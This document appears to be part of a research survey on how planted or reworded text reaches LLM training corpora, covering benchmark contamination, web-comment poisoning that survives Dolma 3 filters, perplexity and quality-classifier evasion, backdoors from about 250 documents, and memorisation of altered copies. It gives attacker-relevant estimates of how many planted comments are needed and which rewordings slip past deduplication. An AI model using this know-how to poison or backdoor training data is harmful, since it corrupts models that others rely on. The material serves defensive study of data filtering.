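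Text matching remains common, though. Zhao and colleagues used embeddings to remove near-duplicates from their training data, but they screened for benchmark questions by removing documents that shared 13-grams with them, 2.3 million in all. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can evade text matching. The corpus's developers still used n-gram matching for their training comparison, applying it to the English documents before translation.

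### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data for later training, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the closest training examples in each of five datasets, then had a language model judge up to 100 of them per dataset.

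The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning.

Under the researchers' broad definition, a training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. One MBPP problem asks for a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate in the web data is a one-line function in another programming language. When the researchers sorted 2,350 duplicate pairs by type, only 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP pairs were paraphrases in the same language. The largest group consisted of different problems that the same algorithm solves. The rates of 76% and 100% are therefore not rates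 of rewording.

Errors by the language model that judged the pairs could also affect these rates. The researchers compared its decisions with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a category, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. They conclude that the true rates are higher than their estimates. This is less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because each problem had hundreds of candidates and even a small error rate could give many problems a false match. A second, stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted, which should have removed many of these errors. For MBPP, about 90% of problems had a duplicate even when the researchers counted only the closest candidate.

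Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. MinHash at a threshold of 0.8 combined with 13-gram matching removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures probably understate what such filters catch in raw data, because the Olmo developers' own decontamination would have already removed many of the easy cases. Filters that compare wording are also not designed to match two different problems just because they share an algorithm.

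### Training on rewritten tests

The same researchers measured how semantic duplicates affect scores by fine-tuning models on rewritten versions of half the MuSR mysteries. They generated each new version from the original story's logical outline, sometimes changing details that did not affect the answer.

In the most realistic version of the experiment, each of the 125 chosen mysteries had four rewritten versions in a training set of 10,000 examples. The researchers based this rate on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP problems, because MuSR had none. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 solved 69% of the original versions of those mysteries, compared with 53% for a model trained without the duplicates. On the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training data, the scores were 62% and 51%. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed similar gains.

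The Qwen models trained on four exact copies of each mystery solved 99% to 100% of the copied mysteries, compared with 74% to 78% when they were trained on four rewritten versions instead. On the remaining mysteries, the two kinds of duplicate gave statistically similar results. The models seem to have memorised answers from the exact copies, but to have learned how to approach this kind of puzzle from both kinds of duplicate.

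The benefit varied by benchmark. In separate experiments, rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped Olmo 3, and one rewriting method lowered its score by more than eight points. The MuSR result for Olmo 3 also depends on when training stops. After five passes, the model trained on duplicates did no better on the remaining mysteries than the model trained without them. Part of the later gap came from a decline in the score of the model trained without duplicates.

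### Small corpora, cooperative planting and few filters

These experiments make it easy for planted text to reach the model. Cui and colleagues planted the text in a corpus they assembled themselves, so they never had to get a page crawled or extracted. The other training tests, by Yang and colleagues and by Spiesberger and colleagues, used fine-tuning sets that the researchers built, containing test questions instead of web pages.

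Larger corpora don't necessarily make the filter test more realistic. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, inserted 818,000 sequences into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers added the sequences after the web text had been filtered for quality, and removed existing documents that matched the planted text so that they would know exactly how many copies each model read. This is a sensible way to study memorisation, but the planted text never had to pass a filter.

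Cui and colleagues ran three filters, all of which looked for repetition or unusual wording. They didn't test whether the pie texts would pass the quality classifiers, length rules and source checks that a web page normally goes through. Graf and colleagues simulated a longer series of filters for planted comments and found that deduplication didn't change how many survived. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of existing data-poisoning tools through four reproduced pipelines. Neither group tested reworded copies of the same text.

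## Quality filters: following planted text from web page to corpus

Duplicate detection is only one of the steps between a web page and a finished corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated that about 4% of comments planted on other people's websites would make it through all of them.

Rewording the comment has little effect on that result, because the filters score the whole page. Rewording matters more when the planted text fills the page.

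### Planted comments on crawled pages

The attacker in this study is an ordinary web user with software that posts comments automatically. This person doesn't control any website or know which pages a developer will use, but can download the filters that open projects publish. The researchers' method, called HalfLife, splits the chance of success into three probabilities, each measured only on the pages that got through the previous step:

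P(in corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first step, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of commenting software and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in the saved pages with planted ones, because posting on live sites could have harmed the sites or their users. Each planted comment was a question and answer totaling about 37 words. They then ran the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models.

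| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together pass about 5.5% of the pages that reach them (28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1%). Multiplying the pass rates of all five steps gives 0.13% of crawled pages, lower than the 0.15% given in the paper's introduction.

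Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison assumes that someone plants a comment on every page that has comments, which would take about 73 million comments in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's October 2026 release.

Planting a few hundred documents would take far less work. About 3.9% of planted comments get through (71.9% × 5.5%), so an attacker would need about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages, because they also count attempts on pages without comments.

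Much of the loss comes from the page's language rather than the planted text. The language filter mainly removes pages that aren't in English, which an attacker could avoid. If English pages pass the other filters at the same rates as pages overall, nearly one in ten comments planted on them would survive.

Other factors would lower the estimate. The researchers checked that automated posting works on their own copy of WordPress, the most common commenting platform, with default settings, but a real site may have a spam filter or a moderator. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. A crawler had also already saved the sampled pages, so a new comment can reach a corpus only if a crawler returns to the page.

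### Why the wording of a comment hardly matters

Deduplication made no difference to survival here because the filter compared whole documents, and a short comment is a small part of most pages. If two unrelated 800-word pages carry the same 37-word comment, they share 33 of their combined 1,500 or more 5-grams, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02. Thousands of copies of a comment could pass such a filter without rewording.

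A filter that looks for repeated passages might find the planted comments, depending on its settings. The comments are roughly 225 bytes long, which is well below Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum but close to the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used, so their method would catch some of them. A repeated-passage filter is the only kind that rewording would help planted comments get past.

Planted comments also survived almost as often as natural ones. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider this difference significant. Both figures are low because most pages with comments fail for reasons unrelated to the comment.

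In a further test, GPT-4.1 wrote comments that made false claims, defamed public figures or misstated which company had made a model. After each round, it received feedback on its earlier attempts and tried again. Survival did not rise significantly, as we would expect if the comment contributes little to the page's score.

One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored 0.003 on the quality classifier, above the threshold of about 0.00001 for its topic. Nothing in the pipeline checks facts, so the absurdity of the claim did not affect the outcome.

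These results come from one pipeline, and a developer could write a filter for comments alone, which would make their wording matter again.

### Why adverts failed as a route

Graf and colleagues found that the text of adverts placed through programmatic advertising, the automated trade in advertising space, doesn't reach the corpus. Such adverts would otherwise seem an even easier way to plant text, because anyone who pays can place them on thousands of sites without each owner's approval.

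Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages saved by Common Crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. Most of the other slots contained signals that the researchers couldn't classify, 0.15% held image banners, and none contained a text advert.

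Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of the adverts appeared in an iframe, a separate document embedded in the page. The browser prevents the surrounding page from reading its contents for security reasons. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds of this text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advert fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

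The test left out sponsored articles because the site owner approves them. Their text is usually part of the page, so an extractor should be able to capture it.

### What a quality classifier scores

Publishing whole pages, as content farms do, differs from leaving comments because the classifier scores everything the publisher wrote, so rewording can change the result.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed how these classifiers work. If a classifier could tell its set of good examples from ordinary web text perfectly, it would give document x the score

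s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of finding such a document in the good set and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it in the web text. A page scores highly if it resembles the good set and is unlike most of the web. A false statement lowers the score only if it makes the page look more like ordinary web text.

The researchers tested this kind of selection by training models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective data. The models generally did better on a benchmark of school science questions, but with most choices of good set, strict selection made them worse at predicting the text in the good set. The researchers conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style and subject than to quality in a broader sense.

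To test the effect of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages from FineWeb in the style of encyclopedia entries without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose for all three classifiers, from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of documents moved from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

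The effect is modest, since rewriting left the decision unchanged for most pages. Some of the higher scores may also be deserved, because a clearly organised page is easier to learn from. To check, the researchers asked people to rate 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, using the same criteria. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those of a language model of the kind that produced the classifiers' training examples. The classifiers therefore seem to learn the bias from the language model's ratings.

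The examples of good text used to train a classifier can also make it favour particular formats. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, mixed benchmark questions into ordinary documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. The one used for the DCLM corpus ranked the questions so highly that filtering with it would increase their share of the corpus. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, didn't noticeably favour them. A planted page that resembles a benchmark question might also be ranked highly by a classifier like DCLM's, though the paper didn't test one.

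Zhang and colleagues provide the closest test of whole planted pages. They collected text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates pages with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in 70% of a sample of the text. Of the collected text, 50.8% survived the C4 pipeline, 13.0% survived FineWeb's and 0.1% survived DCLM's.

A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals, so the errors don't explain these differences. Most of the poison imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule also removes real documentation. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of a sample of real documentation. Applied on its own, DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

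Page format alone can decide whether a page passes the filters. In another test, Zhang and colleagues filled pages with machine-generated nonsense and varied the format one feature at a time. FineWeb's pipeline passed 92% of the pages in their original format. Changing one feature cut the pass rate to 16%, and changing a different one cut it to zero.

The researchers also compared simulated survival with real survival, using pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Two of the Common Crawl releases behind FineWeb contained 36 of these pages. Their reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline passes 3.0% of such pages, so they would expect about one to survive. They searched the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from those releases and found one. A single page is little evidence, but it is consistent with the simulation.

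### Perplexity: gibberish and fluent poison

A filter can also remove text that a language model finds hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. The model reads a text of N tokens and assigns each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the model's average loss per token. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Random words have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can drop every document whose perplexity is above some limit.

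Perplexity filtering works well against nonsense. Nepenthes generates pages by stringing words together according to how often they follow one another in real text, so each phrase is plausible but the whole is incoherent. After Zhang and colleagues stripped the code from these pages, only about 1% passed the perplexity filter they tried. The public pipelines they tested don't include such a filter.

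*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for dataset owners to prove that a developer trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, then uses an optimisation method to find other, unnatural texts that push a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would. The secret never appears in the data. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch, still learned the secret when the poison made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens.

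This method produces jumbles of unrelated words and fragments. A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every text low quality, and the researchers concede that a developer could easily filter them out.

They say the same of perplexity filtering, but the evidence is weaker. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison and no figure for clean text. A perplexity of 8.6 would mean that the text was easy to predict, which can't be right for such a jumble, so the figure may be a logarithm.

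Fluent poisoned text gives a different result. *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) studied how someone might make a model reproduce a copyrighted passage that never appeared in full in its training data, to accuse its developer of infringement. A language model wrote many short texts, each combining a few consecutive words from the passage with new text.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-7B on about 40,000 book excerpts of 32 words each, plus poison that made up 2% of the data. The model then produced text about as close to the passage as the text produced by models trained on 30 or 40 exact copies of it. A perplexity filter could not separate the poison from the book excerpts, because any cutoff that removed most of the poison also removed most of the clean text.

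This was fine-tuning with a high proportion of poison, so it is weak evidence of how much poison pretraining would require. Perplexity is also a noisier measure for 32 words than for a full page. But Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with longer text. The Poison Fountain pages had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that removes the least predictable text would tend to remove real web pages first. The poison was also easier for larger language models to predict. Text reworded by a language model is likely to pass a perplexity filter too, because the model tends to produce probable words.

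Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues had more success with a filter that detects repetition. Their method, ParrotTrap, scores each text by the largest number x for which at least x of its three-word runs each appear in at least x other texts. Poison texts score highly because they contain the same fragments of the passage. When the fragments were five to seven words long, the method could remove over 85% of the poison, but it also removed almost 20% of the clean text. It worked poorly with shorter fragments. The researchers expect that an attacker could get around it by rewording the fragments, but they didn't test whether the model would still learn the passage.

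### If developers filter less

Developers with enough computing power may have reason to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the tokens and the loosest about half. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often going through the data many times.

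Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted clean text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Adding pages with their words in random order also improved the 330-million-parameter model after long training, unless the added text was eight times the size of the original sample.

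The amount of computing at which training without a filter becomes the better choice grows quickly with the size of the corpus. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, the researchers project that amount to be around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that a developer was still filtering heavily in November 2026. The developer started with 245 billion raw web pages and applied rules about form, then separate classifiers for general English pages, science and code. The report describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and the number of tokens that remain.

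If developers dropped these filters, about 18 times as many poisoned pages would reach the corpus, because in the figures from Graf and colleagues the filters remove all but 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments remain after extraction. The poisoned share of the corpus would change much less, because the filters remove ordinary pages with comments at nearly the same rate. Whether the increase matters depends on whether a model is affected by the number of poisoned texts or by their share of the data.

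Mohri and colleagues warn that their result applies to junk, not falsehoods. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. To see how common false statements are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to benchmark questions in four subjects. On average, between two and six pages supported the correct answer, and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. This suggests that accidental errors are rare, but an attacker could choose a subject on which few pages exist.

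The study also gives no reason to stop removing duplicates. A small random sample of a huge archive contains few copies of the same page, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when a developer leaves millions of copies in.

### Training models on planted comments

In a separate set of experiments, Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would affect a model. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Dolma 3 web text with added poison. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

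For each pair of companies, the researchers took 20 questions and answers that the models had not seen. They compared the probability of an answer that favoured the promoted company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison gave the promoted company's version the higher probability 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure, before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training on poison-free examples of helpful answers.

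| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the poison clearly affected every model. At the middle rate, which is not in the table, the largest model's preference rose by 18.7 points, almost as much as with ten times as much poison. After tuning, little of the effect remained in the two largest models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points may be noise.

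Because labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would be easy to filter out, the researchers also tested the shorter "Q" and "A" and no labels at all. All three formats shifted the untuned models by 17 to 21 points at the highest poison rate. After tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2.6 points with "User" and "Assistant", 2.2 with "Q" and "A", and none with the unlabeled format, which looks most like an ordinary comment.

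Even the lowest rate would be hard to reach in a full-sized corpus. DCLM-Baseline, a large open corpus, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 38 million tokens, or about 760,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At a survival rate of 3.9%, an attacker would have to plant more than 19 million comments. If a fixed number of poisoned texts is enough regardless of corpus size, the attacker would have to plant thousands of times fewer.

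The experiments can't show which of these applies, because the larger models were also trained on more text. At the same poisoning rate, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned texts as the smallest, which may be why the lowest rate affected it so much more.

Each model also trained on the same few texts repeatedly. The researchers wrote 60 question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies and used 40 of them in each training run. If each was about 50 tokens long, the largest model trained on every text around 260 times at the lowest rate of poison and 26,000 times at the highest. The poison was therefore repeated rather than reworded, and 10,000 comments that each made the point in different words might have had a weaker or stronger effect.

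## Training experiments: whether reworded copies still change the model

Reworded copies still change a model, but the size of their effect depends on what the model is meant to learn. A reworded copy helps a model memorize an exact passage only a fraction as much as an identical copy does, and the fraction shrinks as the rewording gets heavier. Experiments with invented people and places found that varied wording can work about as well as repetition, and sometimes far better, when the model has to learn a fact well enough to use it.

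In all of these experiments, the researchers put their text directly into the training data, so the results apply only to text that has already got past the filters.

### How much an altered copy counts

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026) measures memorisation with canaries, which are artificial texts added to training data to test later whether the model remembers them. The researchers used a language model to generate 200 canaries of exactly 100 tokens each, and kept half of them out of the training data. They inserted the other half into 100 out-of-copyright books, one canary per book, with one exact copy and nine altered copies at random places. They then trained an existing model, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, on a single pass through the books, which totalled 8.8 million tokens.

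They used membership inference to find out what the model had retained. This test guesses from a model's predictions whether a passage was in its training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text from elsewhere, so a low loss (prediction error) suggests the model was trained on the passage. The test's score is the chance that it ranks a random canary from the books as more likely to have been in the training data than a random canary that was left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

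With GPT-Neo, one exact copy of each canary gave a score of 0.61 and ten exact copies gave 0.96. One exact copy plus nine copies with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced gave 0.92.

These scores depend on the model and the training settings, so the researchers converted them into a relative measure, the exact duplicate equivalent (ρ). They retrained the model with one exact copy of each canary, then two, and so on, to see how many exact copies gave the same score as the altered set. If the set has n versions and its score matches that of ν exact copies, then:

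ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because every set includes one exact copy. In one run, a set with 10 tokens replaced in each altered copy was equivalent to 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65.

The four model families in the study gave similar results. With 10% of the tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Google's Gemma-2B to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. With half of them replaced, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. Changing the learning rate or the type of membership test made little difference.

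The table shows the GPT-Neo results and, in the last column, the chance that a duplicate filter would match such a copy to its source. The calculation uses the formula for random word changes, treats tokens as words, and assumes that the whole page changes at the same rate as the passage.

| Tokens replaced | ρ | Match with FineWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.78 | 30% |
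| 10% | 0.65 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.45 | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.19 | below 0.01% |

A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced would almost always escape this filter, and it still adds nearly two thirds as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Evading the filter therefore takes more copies. The researchers mention earlier work in which models memorised 100-token passages to a useful degree only after 1,000 exact repetitions, which deduplication would remove. At a ρ of 0.65, about 1,540 altered copies would have the same effect, if the relation holds for such large numbers.

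Even copies that share no run of five tokens with the original can help a model memorize it. In one variant, the researchers deleted 20 evenly spaced tokens from each canary, leaving no shared run longer than four tokens, and ρ was still 0.38. Those copies would not evade a filter, because the same tokens were missing from all nine, making them identical to one another. But replacing evenly spaced tokens with different words in each copy gave similar or slightly higher values of ρ.

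Inserting text lowered ρ less than replacing it. With one random token after every 20 tokens of the canary, ρ was 0.83, and with ten random tokens in each gap it was 0.70. When the researchers scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the books, ρ fell to 0.48, so the model had evidently learned to connect the pieces across the inserted tokens when they were kept together. Changing the order of the text had a larger effect than inserting tokens. ρ dropped to about 0.53 when only 10% of the token pairs had their order reversed.

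A passage can leave a statistical trace in a model even when the model cannot reproduce the passage. The researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo the first half of each canary and compared its continuation with the real second half. The average edit similarity was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 after one exact copy plus nine copies with 10% of their tokens replaced, and 0.11 after a single exact copy. Even after ten exact copies, the model reproduced only five of the 100 canaries word for word.

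### Paraphrases count for less

Content farms and careful attackers are more likely to rewrite whole sentences than to swap scattered words. To test the effect of such rewriting, the researchers had three language models write nine paraphrases of each canary, then trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on them.

| Paraphrases written by | ρ | Average number of four-token runs shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
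| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29.4 |

At a ρ of 0.34, ten paraphrases have the same effect as 3.4 exact copies. Matching the effect of 100 exact copies would take about 290 paraphrases by GPT-4o or 770 by Llama. These figures are extrapolations, since the experiment always used nine paraphrases together with one exact copy.

Paraphrases by GPT-4o kept the most wording, but even these would usually get past a duplicate filter. A 100-token passage has just under 100 four-token runs, so sharing 29 of them gives a Jaccard similarity below 0.2. That 29 is an average, however. Some paraphrases kept most of the original wording and others almost none, and the closest ones may account for much of the effect.

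The more wording the paraphrases kept, the better the model memorised the canary. The researchers conclude from this that the model mostly memorised particular tokens rather than the meaning the versions shared. A second experiment supports this conclusion. Replacing 10 tokens with words that fitted the context gave a ρ of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. Replacing 15 tokens with fitting words gave 0.52, so replacing five more tokens lowered ρ slightly more than using random words did. Even copies with 15 random words had a higher ρ, at 0.43, than any set of paraphrases.

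One comparison in their data is consistent with meaning having some effect. Copies with 25 random replacements shared more four-token runs with the original than GPT-4o's paraphrases did (33 against 29), but had a lower ρ (0.29 against 0.34). The gap is small and could have other causes. The researchers don't rule out a limited role for meaning, and they note that using small models and brief additional training may lead them to underestimate it.

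### Altered copies in a deduplicated corpus

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* also looks for altered copies in real training data. It examines SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus made from a larger one by removing documents with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity above 0.8. That step deleted about half the text, but more than 700,000 different 100-token sequences still appeared at least 1,000 times each, inside documents that otherwise differed.

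The researchers picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the corpus for altered copies, and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits of the original and more than 20,000 within 50. In the canary experiments, copies within 14 edits had a ρ of at least 0.6. At a ρ of 0.6, the 4,000 altered copies would have the same effect as about 2,400 exact copies, which is more than the 1,000 exact copies in the corpus.

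Removing every passage that shares 50 consecutive tokens with another, as Lee and colleagues proposed, would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30. The researchers trained GPT-Neo on sets of such copies to check that they behave like the artificial ones. The value of ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 edits and 0.32 for copies 41 to 50 edits away.

These numbers are for unusually common passages, and a typical sentence in the corpus would have far fewer altered copies. The published examples include Wikipedia articles about French communes that all follow one template, software licences with small formatting differences, and excerpts from books. The numbers measure how much repeated text a document-level filter leaves behind when nobody is trying to evade it.

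### When models respond to meaning

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of experiment, comparing the changes that various texts make to a model's parameters. Their results suggest that meaning matters more as models improve.

During training, software calculates how the loss on a text would change if each parameter changed slightly. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Training then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, training on either one changes the model in a similar way. The researchers compared gradients using cosine similarity, the formula that filters use to compare embeddings.

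Researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. For the other three, they swapped 5% of the characters, deleted 5% of the words, or capitalised every second character. They compared each version's gradient with that of the original page, and used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

In weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English page, because features such as language and capitalisation dominated the gradient. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer than unrelated pages. The same shift happened during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

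The translations are more informative than the word deletions. Deleting a few words leaves most of the wording in place, but a Chinese translation shares hardly any tokens with its English source, so shared wording can't explain much of the similarity between their gradients. Kazdan and colleagues did not test paraphrases. If a page and its Chinese translation produce similar gradients, an English paraphrase probably would too, but the experiment doesn't show how similar they would be.

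Even a weak resemblance can matter when there are many copies. Suppose that g is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, after subtracting the average gradient of all texts. In the researchers' mathematical model, the combined push from n such texts, compared with the push from one, is then:

√(n(1 + g(n − 1)))

For 250 identical texts, g is 1 and the combined push is 250 times that of one text. For 250 unrelated texts, g is 0 and the pushes mostly cancel out, so the factor is about 16. With a g of only 0.1, it is about 80. The value 0.1 is an illustration, and the formula adds up the pushes as if the model did not change during training. In real training, the gradient changes as the model learns the text, so later copies may add less.

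The researchers' own concern is that training is wasted if a capable model learns much the same thing from two differently worded pages, because the corpus then contains less new information than its size suggests. They embedded 192 million web pages and found that close neighbours became more common at a steady rate as samples grew to about a million pages, then much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the acceleration began at about a tenth of that size.

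To estimate the harm, the researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of limited size. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the larger the model, the more they raised its loss. The repeats were exact copies, because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They describe exact copies as a worst case, so the harm from reworded repeats is still uncertain.

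### Remembering a passage and learning a claim

These findings are consistent with the low values of ρ for paraphrases, because ρ measures how well a model predicts one particular string, whereas a gradient reflects everything a text changes in the model. A model could learn what a passage says from a paraphrase and still predict the passage's exact wording poorly.

The models also differ. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports paraphrase results for only one model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. In its tests replacing individual tokens, ρ was similar for versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't repeat the paraphrase test at the larger size. Kazdan and colleagues found that meaning has more influence in more capable models, so ρ for paraphrases might be higher in much larger models.

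Someone who plants text rarely needs a model to remember an exact sentence. A company that wants a model to recommend its printers doesn't care how the recommendation is worded. Research on how models learn facts is therefore more relevant here than research on how they memorize exact text.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, and tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of question about the other half. In the main experiments, they kept the model and training settings the same and varied only the biographies.

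| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

The model trained on a single version of each biography could complete the text almost perfectly, so it had memorised it, but it had not connected most of the facts to the person's name. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With a single version, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time at points earlier than the word just before the employer. The model seemed to work out each fact from the preceding sentences. With five shuffled versions, the classifier identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

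In this experiment, changing the order of the sentences made the facts easier for the model to use than changing the wording did. An n-gram filter would still catch copies that are only reordered, but a rewrite that changes both the wording and the order can pass the filter, and the model learned best from that version.

The difference between one wording and several is probably smaller in normal pretraining. These models had about 124 million parameters and were trained on every biography hundreds of times, with no other text until fine-tuning. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, models trained on one wording of each biography answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, although questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture. Varying the biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one.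 A web corpus contains many questions and many varied accounts of the same events, so a model trained on it may be able to use a claim that appears in only one wording.

### Repeated and reworded facts during pretraining

A test closer to normal pretraining gave a more even result. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints. They added 120 short passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the models' normal training data. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. In one version of the experiment the wording was identical each time, and in another it was a new paraphrase.

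The researchers tracked the probability of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one that reworded it, and one that required the model to combine several facts from it. The probability jumped each time the model trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text.

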